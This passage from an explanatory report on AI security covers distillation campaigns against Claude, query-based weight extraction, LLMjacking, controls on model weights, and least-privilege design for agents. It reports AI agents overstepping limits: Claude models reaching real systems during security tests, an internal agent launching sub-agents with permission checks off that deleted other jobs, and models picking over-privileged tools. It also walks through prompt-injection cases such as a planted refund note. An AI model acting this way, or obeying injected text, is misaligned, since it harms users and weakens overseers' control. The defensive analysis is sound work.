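Here p_θ is the probability the student assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, so the attacker needs only the answers, and the student can have a different size and architecture.

A capable attacker would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many hard problems and training makes its correct answers more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on mathematics problems. They measured single-attempt accuracy and "pass@k", the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning usually improved single-attempt accuracy more, while distillation improved pass@k more when k was large. A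 distilled student could therefore solve more problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning then taught it to solve them reliably. Students trained with both methods were the most accurate, although the researchers could test the combination only on small models.

The student's final ability comes partly from the teacher and partly from its own practice, so it is hard to say how much of that ability the attacker took.

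Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful for training a student model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now return only a summary of that reasoning. But Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand such summaries, and students trained on the expansions were about as accurate as students trained on the full reasoning.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims of model stealing: accuracy, which means matching the target's performance on some kind of task, and fidelity, which means giving nearly the same output as the target for every input. A stolen weight file provides both. Distillation mainly provides accuracy, and the student model may behave quite differently from the target on anything the target's answers didn't cover. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser,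 wrote in April that foreign developers can't reproduce the full capabilities of US models by distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. This is plausible because the copy runs without the developer's filters, as stolen weights would, and an attacker can leave refusals out of the training data.

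### Anthropic's accusations in 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its response. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the developers went through resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, a new one replaced it.

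In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba's total between May and July was over 151 million exchanges. The table combines the counts from February and September. All of them are minimums except the numbers of accounts for Moonshot and Zhipu.

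| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Accounts mentioned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | – |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
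| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | 1,500 |

These counts don't measure how much each student learned, because developers used the exchanges in different ways. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also accused a seventh developer, SenseTime, of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

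The accused companies have said little. CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment in February, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) quotes no reply. Alibaba hadn't replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress.

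China's commerce ministry did reply to a related accusation. In July, Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop. The ministry said that such accusations lacked any evidence and were a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. In CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry also pointed to the very short interval between the releases of US and Chinese models.

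The double-standard argument is reasonable if the complaint is about distillation itself, which Anthropic calls a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. It doesn't apply to the complaint about fraudulent accounts, because many leading Chinese models are free to download and a US company can distil them without pretending to be someone else.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions because only Anthropic has the full logs. It says it matched internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests to particular companies, and in some cases to individual researchers. Anthropic competes with these companies and has argued that their campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory, which makes Anthropic's claims somewhat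 more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the developers.

The White House's claim that Moonshot copied Fable has less support than the claim that it used Claude. In its September report, Anthropic says Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to the Opus models, and it mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the Mythos models. That case appears to be Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up on Fable after the model's safeguards interfered.

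People also disagree about how much distillation helped. CyberScoop reports that the US agencies described it as the core of Chinese developers' strategy, not merely a supplement. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning, arguing that this would cost too much and wouldn't improve the student very much. The exchange counts can't settle the question. Settling it would require comparing the finished models with versions trained without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could do.

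### Recovering actual weights through queries

Distillation gives the attacker a new set of weights. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that queries can also reveal some of the target model's weights.

Their attack targets the last layer of the model, which turns h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the internal numbers g(p), computed from the prompt p, by a matrix W with l rows and h columns:

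z = W · g(p).

The vocabulary size l is much larger than h (32,000 versus 8,192 in the largest LLaMA model, for example). The lists of scores z can therefore vary in only h independent directions, whatever prompts the attacker sends. Once the attacker has collected more than h lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent directions reveals h, and the same calculation recovers W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

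Commercial APIs didn't return the full list of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the whole list by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes extracting the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, with OpenAI's permission. The researchers also found the hidden dimension h (the width of the model's internal vectors) for a version of GPT-3.5. They estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

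The last layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues tested their method, it contains 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million of the model's 65 billion (roughly 0.4%). Nobody could run the model with that layer alone, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

### Using someone else's model

Suppose someone steals the key that the support company uses to rent its model. The thief can send the model any prompt, and the company gets the bill. The thief can't issue refunds, because the payment system requires a different key. When the company cancels the stolen key, the thief loses access to the model and has no copy of it.

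Security researchers call this "LLMjacking", a term that also covers using model servers that their owners have left open to the internet. The security company Symantec studied the practice in 2026 with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and received more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The total is therefore mostly a count of attempts to find or gain access, and doesn't show how many attackers there were.

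One request contained the complete instructions for an attack agent and about 74 tool definitions. The tools were for scanning the internet for targets, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling a network of hijacked computers. The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval and described reading other people's keys as ordinary development work.

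The attacker had a harness and tools but needed a model to choose each action. The tools would have run on the attacker's side, against other victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the honeypot didn't run the tools. Symantec's report doesn't give the number of real victims, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

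Two other security firms saw similar activity. Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy servers between March and May 2026. Two of them used the servers to run automated hacking tools. In June, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed server to power a similar tool. It cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models. Ollama usually runs models that anyone can download, so an intruder on such a server mainly gains free computing power and anonymity.

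An owner can cancel a key only after noticing the theft. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A sudden rise in spending can reveal the theft, but a careful thief may use too little to stand out, as Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew in *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. Cancelling one key doesn't stop an attacker who has others, and the agent Symantec captured carried tools for finding more.

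A thief who loses access to the model also keeps whatever they have already made with it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Similarly, a distiller who loses a stolen key keeps the answers already collected.

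### Which of these is theft of weights?

| | Theft of the weight file | Distillation | Stolen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker takes | The weights | Answers, which then train another model | Use of the model at someone else's expense |
| How faithful the copy is | Exact | Similar skill on some tasks, with different weights | No copy, since the attacker uses the original |
| Whether the owner can revoke it | No | The owner can close accounts but can't recall the answers or the student | Yes, by cancelling the key or closing the server |
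| Which defence applies | Restrict who can read the file and where it can go | Verify customers, look for patterns across accounts and reveal less reasoning | Protect and replace keys, require a login and limit spending |

Copying the weights file is the only one of these attacks that takes all the weights. The attack by Carlini and colleagues took a tiny share of them. Distilling the model or using it with a stolen key doesn't take any.

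A government that worries about who gains dangerous capabilities may care little whether a rival copied the weights or trained a student that is nearly as good, especially since nobody can take back either one. The similar harm may justify similar penalties, but the two call for different defences. A developer could secure its weight file perfectly and still lose capabilities to distillation, because it sends answers to customers all day. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, points out that a single distillation query looks the same as a legitimate one. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts, which would do nothing to stop an intruder from copying the file.

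The support company can leave both of those problems to the developer, because it doesn't hold the weights or sell the model's answers. But it holds a key to the model, so it needs to be able to notice unusual use and cancel that key quickly.

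## Confidentiality controls

A confidentiality control restricts who can read or copy information, or where they can send it. An AI developer needs such controls for its model weights, code and research ideas. The support company needs them for the keys its agent uses and the customer records the agent reads. These secrets differ greatly in size and in how many people work with them, so a measure that protects one may not protect another.

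### Few copies and few people

RAND argued in 2024 that weights are easier to secure than a model's architecture. An engineer can remember an architecture, and many researchers need to know its details for their work. Nobody can memorize a file of several terabytes, and most people who use the weights can send the model prompts and study its answers without reading the file itself. A developer can therefore keep the file on a few servers and give its staff an interface that has no command for copying it. But customers expect the model to be available at all times, so the developer can't completely disconnect those servers from outside networks.

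RAND's separate list of basic controls includes encrypting the weights and giving people only the access their role requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that are more specific.

Suppose a thief lures an engineer to a fake login page. The engineer signs in with a hardware key, a small device that responds only to the genuine site, so the thief gets nothing usable. The thief might then try to install spyware on the engineer's laptop, but the laptop runs only software that Anthropic has approved. If the thief steals a valid access token, Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations that come from outside an approved network, and privileged sessions expire after an hour. Access to the weights also needs a second employee's approval. If the thief gets past these controls, another blocks copying the weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. Limits on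 outbound traffic slow any direct transfer while monitoring software looks for unusual patterns.

A skilled enough attacker could probably get past any one of these controls, but would have to get past several without anyone noticing. An employee who already works with the weights has fewer controls to get past, so the number of such employees matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. This reduction was part of an effort that began in April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

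### Limits on outbound data

A limit on outbound data exploits the size of the weight file. If the file has S bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, sending the file takes

t = 8S / r seconds,

because each byte has eight bits. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Outbound speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours |
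| 100 megabits per second | 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could start the transfer when the staff go home and finish before midnight. At 10 megabits per second, it would take nine days. The slower speed doesn't prevent the theft, but it gives the owner more time to notice and cut the connection.

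These times assume that the thief sends one terabyte through a single exit and uses all of its capacity without a break. The theft could take longer, because other traffic would share the connection and a frontier model may take up several terabytes. It could also be faster. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a thief who can run programs on the server could round each weight to 4 bits, which loses some quality but cuts 9.3 days to 2.3. If the limit applies to each server separately, a thief who controls 100 servers that may each send 10 megabits per second can send 1 gigabit per second in total and finish in 2.2 hours. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

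A developer that limits outgoing traffic also has to leave room for the model's answers. A 750-word answer takes up about 5 kilobytes, so a 10-megabit connection could carry about 250 of them per second, which is enough for a small service but not a popular one. At that length, the answers in the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would total about three quarters of a terabyte. A popular developer can't cap its total traffic at a very low speed, but it can put the tight limit on the servers that store the weights and let only answers leave the servers that run the model. A thief might then try to disguise pieces of the weights as answers.

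A second kind of limit is on where data may go. Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, so a program can reach an outside address only if someone has allowed it. OpenAI adopted a similar rule to protect its weights, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report.

### Encrypting weights while they are in use

Encryption can protect a file on a disk or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Anyone who controls the server's operating system could then read them from memory. Confidential computing is a way to prevent this with features built into the processor:

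1. The processor creates an encryption key that never leaves the chip and sets aside a protected area of memory.
2. It encrypts whatever it writes to that area and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the operating system and the server's administrators see scrambled data.
3. It computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement is called an attestation.
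4. The owner of the weights checks the attestation, and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the processor is genuine and the software is the expected version.

Physical attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how much this depends on who has physical access to the server. For *Battering RAM*, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a roughly $50 circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. The board behaves normally while the server starts up, then redirects memory addresses. This let the researchers read and change protected data on Intel processors and defeat AMD's attestation.

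*TEE.fail*, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, describes an attack that only records the traffic between processor and memory. The processors tested always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so an observer can spot repetitions and work out what they mean. With less than $1,000 of equipment, the researchers recovered keys that sign attestations. A thief with such a key could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the owner would then send it the key to the weights. The researchers showed that forged attestations also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips.

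These attacks require someone to open the server and attach a device. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Confidential computing is still useful against an intruder who has taken over the operating system remotely, but it offers much less protection against a data-centre technician who works for a foreign state. That matters for a company like Anthropic, which offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and so depends on data centres it doesn't control.

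### Compartments for code and ideas

A limit on outbound data designed to protect weights is almost useless for protecting source code. The 512,000 lines of Claude Code that leaked in March would come to about 20 megabytes at 40 characters per line. Even at 10 megabits per second, sending them would take only about 16 seconds.

Research ideas can be even smaller, so developers rely on compartmentalization, which limits how many people know each one. According to Babel, OpenAI used "information tenting" while developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry. Staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in a shared office. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms.

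Restricting what researchers can share with each other hinders them more than guarding a file does. Researchers who can't copy the weights can still send the model prompts and run most experiments, but those who can't read a colleague's code or hear about a failed experiment may waste weeks repeating it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who all talk freely, forming 4,950 pairs who can exchange ideas. If the laboratory splits them into ten sealed teams of ten, only 450 pairs remain. A spy in one team then has access to about a tenth of the work, but more than 90% of the original pairs can no longer exchange ideas.

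Teams also catch each other's mistakes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had repeatedly trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The filters had been misconfigured for several generations of models, and Anthropic named poor communication between teams as one of the causes. Nobody blamed secrecy, but stricter compartments would presumably make such mistakes more common and harder to find.

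In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND expects that at the highest levels of protection, security will conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. It doesn't recommend maximum protection for everything. A developer that thinks spies are more likely to target its weights might reasonably defend them against states while giving its insights only industry-standard protection.

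### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale for weights has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A system at a given level should be able to stop most attacks by the corresponding class, though this is a judgment and not a guarantee. The study of insights uses a parallel scale that builds on the one for weights.

| Level | Attacker the system should usually stop | What protecting insights at this level involves |
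|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | Basic security measures |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | Good industry practice, with little burden on daily work |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Formal classification of data, programs to detect disloyal insiders, separated networks and checks on suppliers |
| SL4 | Major state, standard operation | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |
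| SL5 | Leading state, top priority | The same kinds of measures with stricter separation |

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on August 25, proposes a detailed standard for reaching SL3. Developers previously had only RAND's general description to work from. The standard contains 262 controls, which RAND adapted from a NIST catalogue. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

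SL3 is aimed at organized criminals and insiders, so a developer could implement all 262 controls and still be vulnerable to a determined state. RAND also thinks developers may need government help to reach the top two levels for insights.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times report of December 4 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited security assessments and relied on two unnamed people for the ratings. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. When the FT report came out, no developer could have been working toward RAND's new standard for much more than three months.

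In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen said that stopping a state like China would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow research. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require them to.

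Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights. It agreed that countering states would take more investment, and said this was a matter of national security that required companies and governments to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

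The rating is also consistent with what Anthropic has published. Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own ASL-3 standard, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes "sophisticated insiders" and states that use previously unknown software flaws. The February risk report defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, it could include ordinary engineers and possibly employees of cloud providers. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insiders, so a developer that only met ASL-3 could fall short of it.

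Anthropic's August risk report kept the same exclusions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the report's appendix on weight security, where Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop the excluded attackers. Anthropic gives three reasons why the problem is getting harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are improving, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close other routes by verifying customers carefully and making distillation difficult.

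The appendix lists the same ten controls as in February, but Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The caveats could be trivial, or one could be a large exception to the outbound limit. Outsiders can't tell, so the list is better evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do than of how well the controls work.

The August report also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic sold at the time. Outsiders can't distil such a model through a public API, so anyone who wants it has to break in or recruit an insider. The commentator thezvi argues that its theft would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 protection is not enough. This seems right, since an unreleased model would interest the attackers whom ASL-3 excludes from its scope.

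On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had begun to require tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and was replacing outside software with its own where it could. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He also said that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied in January. Six weeks is shorter than the six to 12 months that RAND allows for SL3, but Anthropic had begun working on its security well before November.

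### Secrets that a deployed agent handles

The support company has no weights to protect, but its agent handles secrets. The most dangerous are the credentials for the payment system and the mail server. The company can keep these in a separate service, as Anthropic does with the vault in its managed agents. To refund $60, the model writes a call that names the order and the amount. The harness passes the call to the credential service, which adds the payment key and forwards the call to the payment system. The key never enters the model's context, so an attacker can't use an email to make the model reveal it. Anthropic asks organizations that test its models for hacking ability to keep their API keys outside the test environment too.

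A second precaution makes stolen keys less useful. The support company could also use Anthropic's rule that sensitive operations must come from an approved network. If its payment provider accepts refund calls only from the company's own servers, a thief who copies the key can't use it from elsewhere.

The company can also remove personal details before they reach the model. The agent needs an order's shipping status and price, but not the customer's full card number or date of birth. The account lookup can leave those fields out, so a hijacked agent can't reveal them. If a reply must include a detail such as a street address, the harness can give the model a placeholder and insert the real address when it sends the email.

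Redaction can hide errors from the agent. An agent that sees only a placeholder for an address can't notice that the customer mistyped the house number. Redaction also works much better on database fields than on free text, because customers sometimes paste their card details into an email, and software that searches for such details will miss some of them.

The last measure is to restrict where the agent can send data. The harness could let it email only the address already on file for the customer, and block all other outbound connections except those to the model's API, the mail server and the payment system. A fraudster could then no longer get the agent to forward a customer's order history to a new address. This removes one part of what security writers call the "lethal trifecta": private data, text from strangers, and a way to send data out.

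An approved destination isn't always safe. Gemini leaked private meetings through the user's own calendar, which it had legitimate reasons to write to. In the Salesforce demonstration, the agent changed the email addresses on file. If the support agent could do that, restricting it to emailing the address on file wouldn't stop it from sending customers' details to an attacker. The restriction works only if the agent can't change the approved addresses. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that it has spent the most engineering effort on this kind of containment, which includes isolated environments and outbound controls. Many of its most surprising security failures have also occurred in this area.

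Outbound restrictions also limit an agent's authority, because they determine which outside systems it can affect. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Closing that connection would have prevented the harm, even though no one was trying to steal a secret from the environment.

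### Harm that needs no secret

Most confidentiality controls would not prevent the $190 refund for headphones that arrived safely, because the fraud doesn't leak any secrets. The credential service adds the payment key to the agent's call, so the fraudster doesn't need it. The order record contains no sensitive field that the company could have removed, and the reply goes to the address on file. Similarly, the Claude browser agent in Anthropic's tests deleted its user's emails without having to reveal any of them.

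A similar incident happened inside Anthropic without an attacker. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because nothing was monitoring it. No secrets are known to have left the cluster, and controls on what leaves a system can't prevent this kind of damage inside it.

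### Should a company hide its agent's instructions?

Many companies tell their agents never to reveal their instructions, reasoning that an attacker who can't read the rules can't plan around them. This reasoning has some merit, because an attacker without the exact text can't practise on an accurate private copy of the agent and has to experiment on the real one, where the company might notice.

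The order to keep the instructions secret is only another instruction, so an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore it. Guo and colleagues found that persistent people sometimes succeed even against a model trained to resist them.

The agent's ordinary answers also reveal its rules. Suppose the company keeps secret the price above which it requires a photograph of damaged goods. A customer can ask whether a $100 item needs a photograph, then ask about $50 or $150 depending on the answer. Each answer halves the remaining range, so eight questions are enough to find any whole-dollar threshold from $1 to $200. The company could refuse to answer such questions, but honest customers need to know what to send.

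Secrecy is easier to justify when it covers an unfixed weakness. Anthropic left the details of some gaps in its monitoring of internal agents out of the public version of its August report, to keep them out of search results and training data. thezvi reports that when Anthropic asked several of its models to guess the most important gaps, they didn't mention the withheld ones. But a researcher from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several other vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Withholding the details apparently kept the models from learning about the known gaps for a while, but it didn't address vulnerabilities Anthropic had yet to discover.

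The support company can reasonably keep its agent's instructions private, because doing so takes little effort and may slow some fraudsters down. But it should assume that the instructions will leak, as with the harness code, and never put a payment key or another customer's details in them.

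## Authority limits

An authority limit restricts what an agent can do, whatever anyone tells it. For example, the $200 ceiling on refunds doesn't stop a fraudster from deceiving the model about the headphones, but it limits what the deception can cost. The limit works whether or not anyone recognizes the attack, which is useful because even well-defended models sometimes follow instructions in a hostile email.

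### Least privilege and capabilities

The oldest rule for setting such limits is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, a program should have only the privileges it needs to do its job. In practice, organizations grant far more. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions.

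People leave unused permissions in place because they cause no trouble in normal use, but a hijacked agent can use them. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant asked to summarize the open issues in one GitHub project. The task requires only two read-only tools, but if the user logs in with an older, broad type of token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. An instruction planted in a public project reportedly led one agent to read its user's private code and publish it. A token that could only read that public project would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing program, which requires write permission.

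Least privilege alone doesn't solve the confused-deputy problem, because Hardy's compiler needed both of its authorities. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which require each request to carry the right it relies on. In the headphones email, the planted note claims that the billing team has approved a refund. If the company used capabilities, the billing system would approve a refund by issuing an unforgeable token for one order and one amount, and the refund tool would pay only when it received that token. Even if the model treated the note as true, it would have no token to present, so the tool would not pay the refund.

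Requiring a token for refunds works if the company can decide who gets one without asking the model. The order system could issue a token automatically when the courier reports a parcel lost, but not when a customer says their headphones arrived broken. If the company lets the model issue tokens for such claims, a customer can again get a refund by writing a persuasive email.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much, and that capabilities work best when each covers a single object and call and expires quickly. In the works they reviewed, they found no agent framework that applies this approach all the way from the user to the service that carries out the action.

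### Five places to apply the rule

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels. The last column shows how the support company might apply each one.

| Level | What the company restricts | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | It sees the account lookup, refund and reply tools, but no tool for changing the payout account |
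| Invocation | Whether the current step may use a tool | It can't issue a refund while answering a question about delivery times |
| Argument | The object, recipient or amount in a call | It can refund only the order under discussion, to the original card, up to the price paid |
| Data | How much a tool returns to the model | The lookup returns the price and shipping status but not the card number |
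| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that translates emails gets no tools |

The headphones refund gets past the first two levels, because the agent needs the refund tool and a complaint about a missing order is a good reason to consider a refund. The company has to catch it at the argument level, by comparing the order with the courier's record. Common access systems don't help much with this check. A standard permission such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient, and the large cloud providers' controls can restrict which kinds of tool an agent calls but don't check whether a particular call serves the user's task.

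The company also has to decide where to run these checks. A check close to the model can use the most information about the task, but a call that takes another route can bypass it. A check at the payment provider is much harder to bypass, but the provider receives only a valid credential and an amount. It therefore makes sense for the harness to compare the claim with the courier's record and for the payment provider to enforce the $200 ceiling independently.

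Checking each call separately misses problems that arise when calls are combined. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location and contacts may work out a relationship that none of the three reveals alone. Authority can also become outdated during a long task, because a call that was appropriate as the first step may be wrong by the fiftieth, after the user has changed the instructions.

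### Do agents use their privileges sparingly?

Excess permissions would matter less if agents avoided using them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so when no attacker is involved. They wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and business. Each offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. To imitate real software, they made the low-privilege tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns while an untried low-privilege one remained.

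Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

Some of this behaviour seems forgivable, since a person might also give up after two tools fail. But the errors had nothing to do with privileges, and an attacker who can make a narrow tool fail could exploit this behaviour.

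Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce how often it chose tools with more privileges than it needed. After such training, one Qwen model's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models to prefer low privileges helped, but less so once tools started to fail. Training models directly to avoid over-privileged choices worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% of scenarios. That is still too high for a company to rely on the agent to ignore tools it doesn't need.

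The alternative is to take those tools away, but someone first has to find out which ones they are. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did this by experiment. They removed tools, reran the task in a resettable test environment, and measured how much the success rate changed. The necessity of a tool for a task is

N = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it).

In one example, an operations assistant had 47 tools and had to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. Removing the tool for reading cloud files cut the success rate from 0.93 to 0.05, a drop (N) of 0.88. The assistant ran terminal commands in 31% of its unrestricted attempts, so an administrator who looked only at usage would have kept the terminal tool. But removing it made no measurable difference, because the assistant could read the same logs another way.

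Luo and colleagues tested the method on 325 tasks with 160 tools in total. They trained a model on experimental results to predict which sets of tools would suffice, then grouped similar tasks into roles, each with a fixed set of tools. The average number of tools available fell from 45.7 to 9.9, while task success fell only from 79.4% to 78.2%. In 486 injection tests, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action 6.1% of the time, down from 58.2%.

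These are large gains for very little lost work. They come from simulated environments and older models such as GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not apply to real deployments or newer models. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that required permission to make changes. The support agent's refunds belong in that group, because any experiment would show that the agent needs the refund tool.

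### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, all at once. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to collect the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

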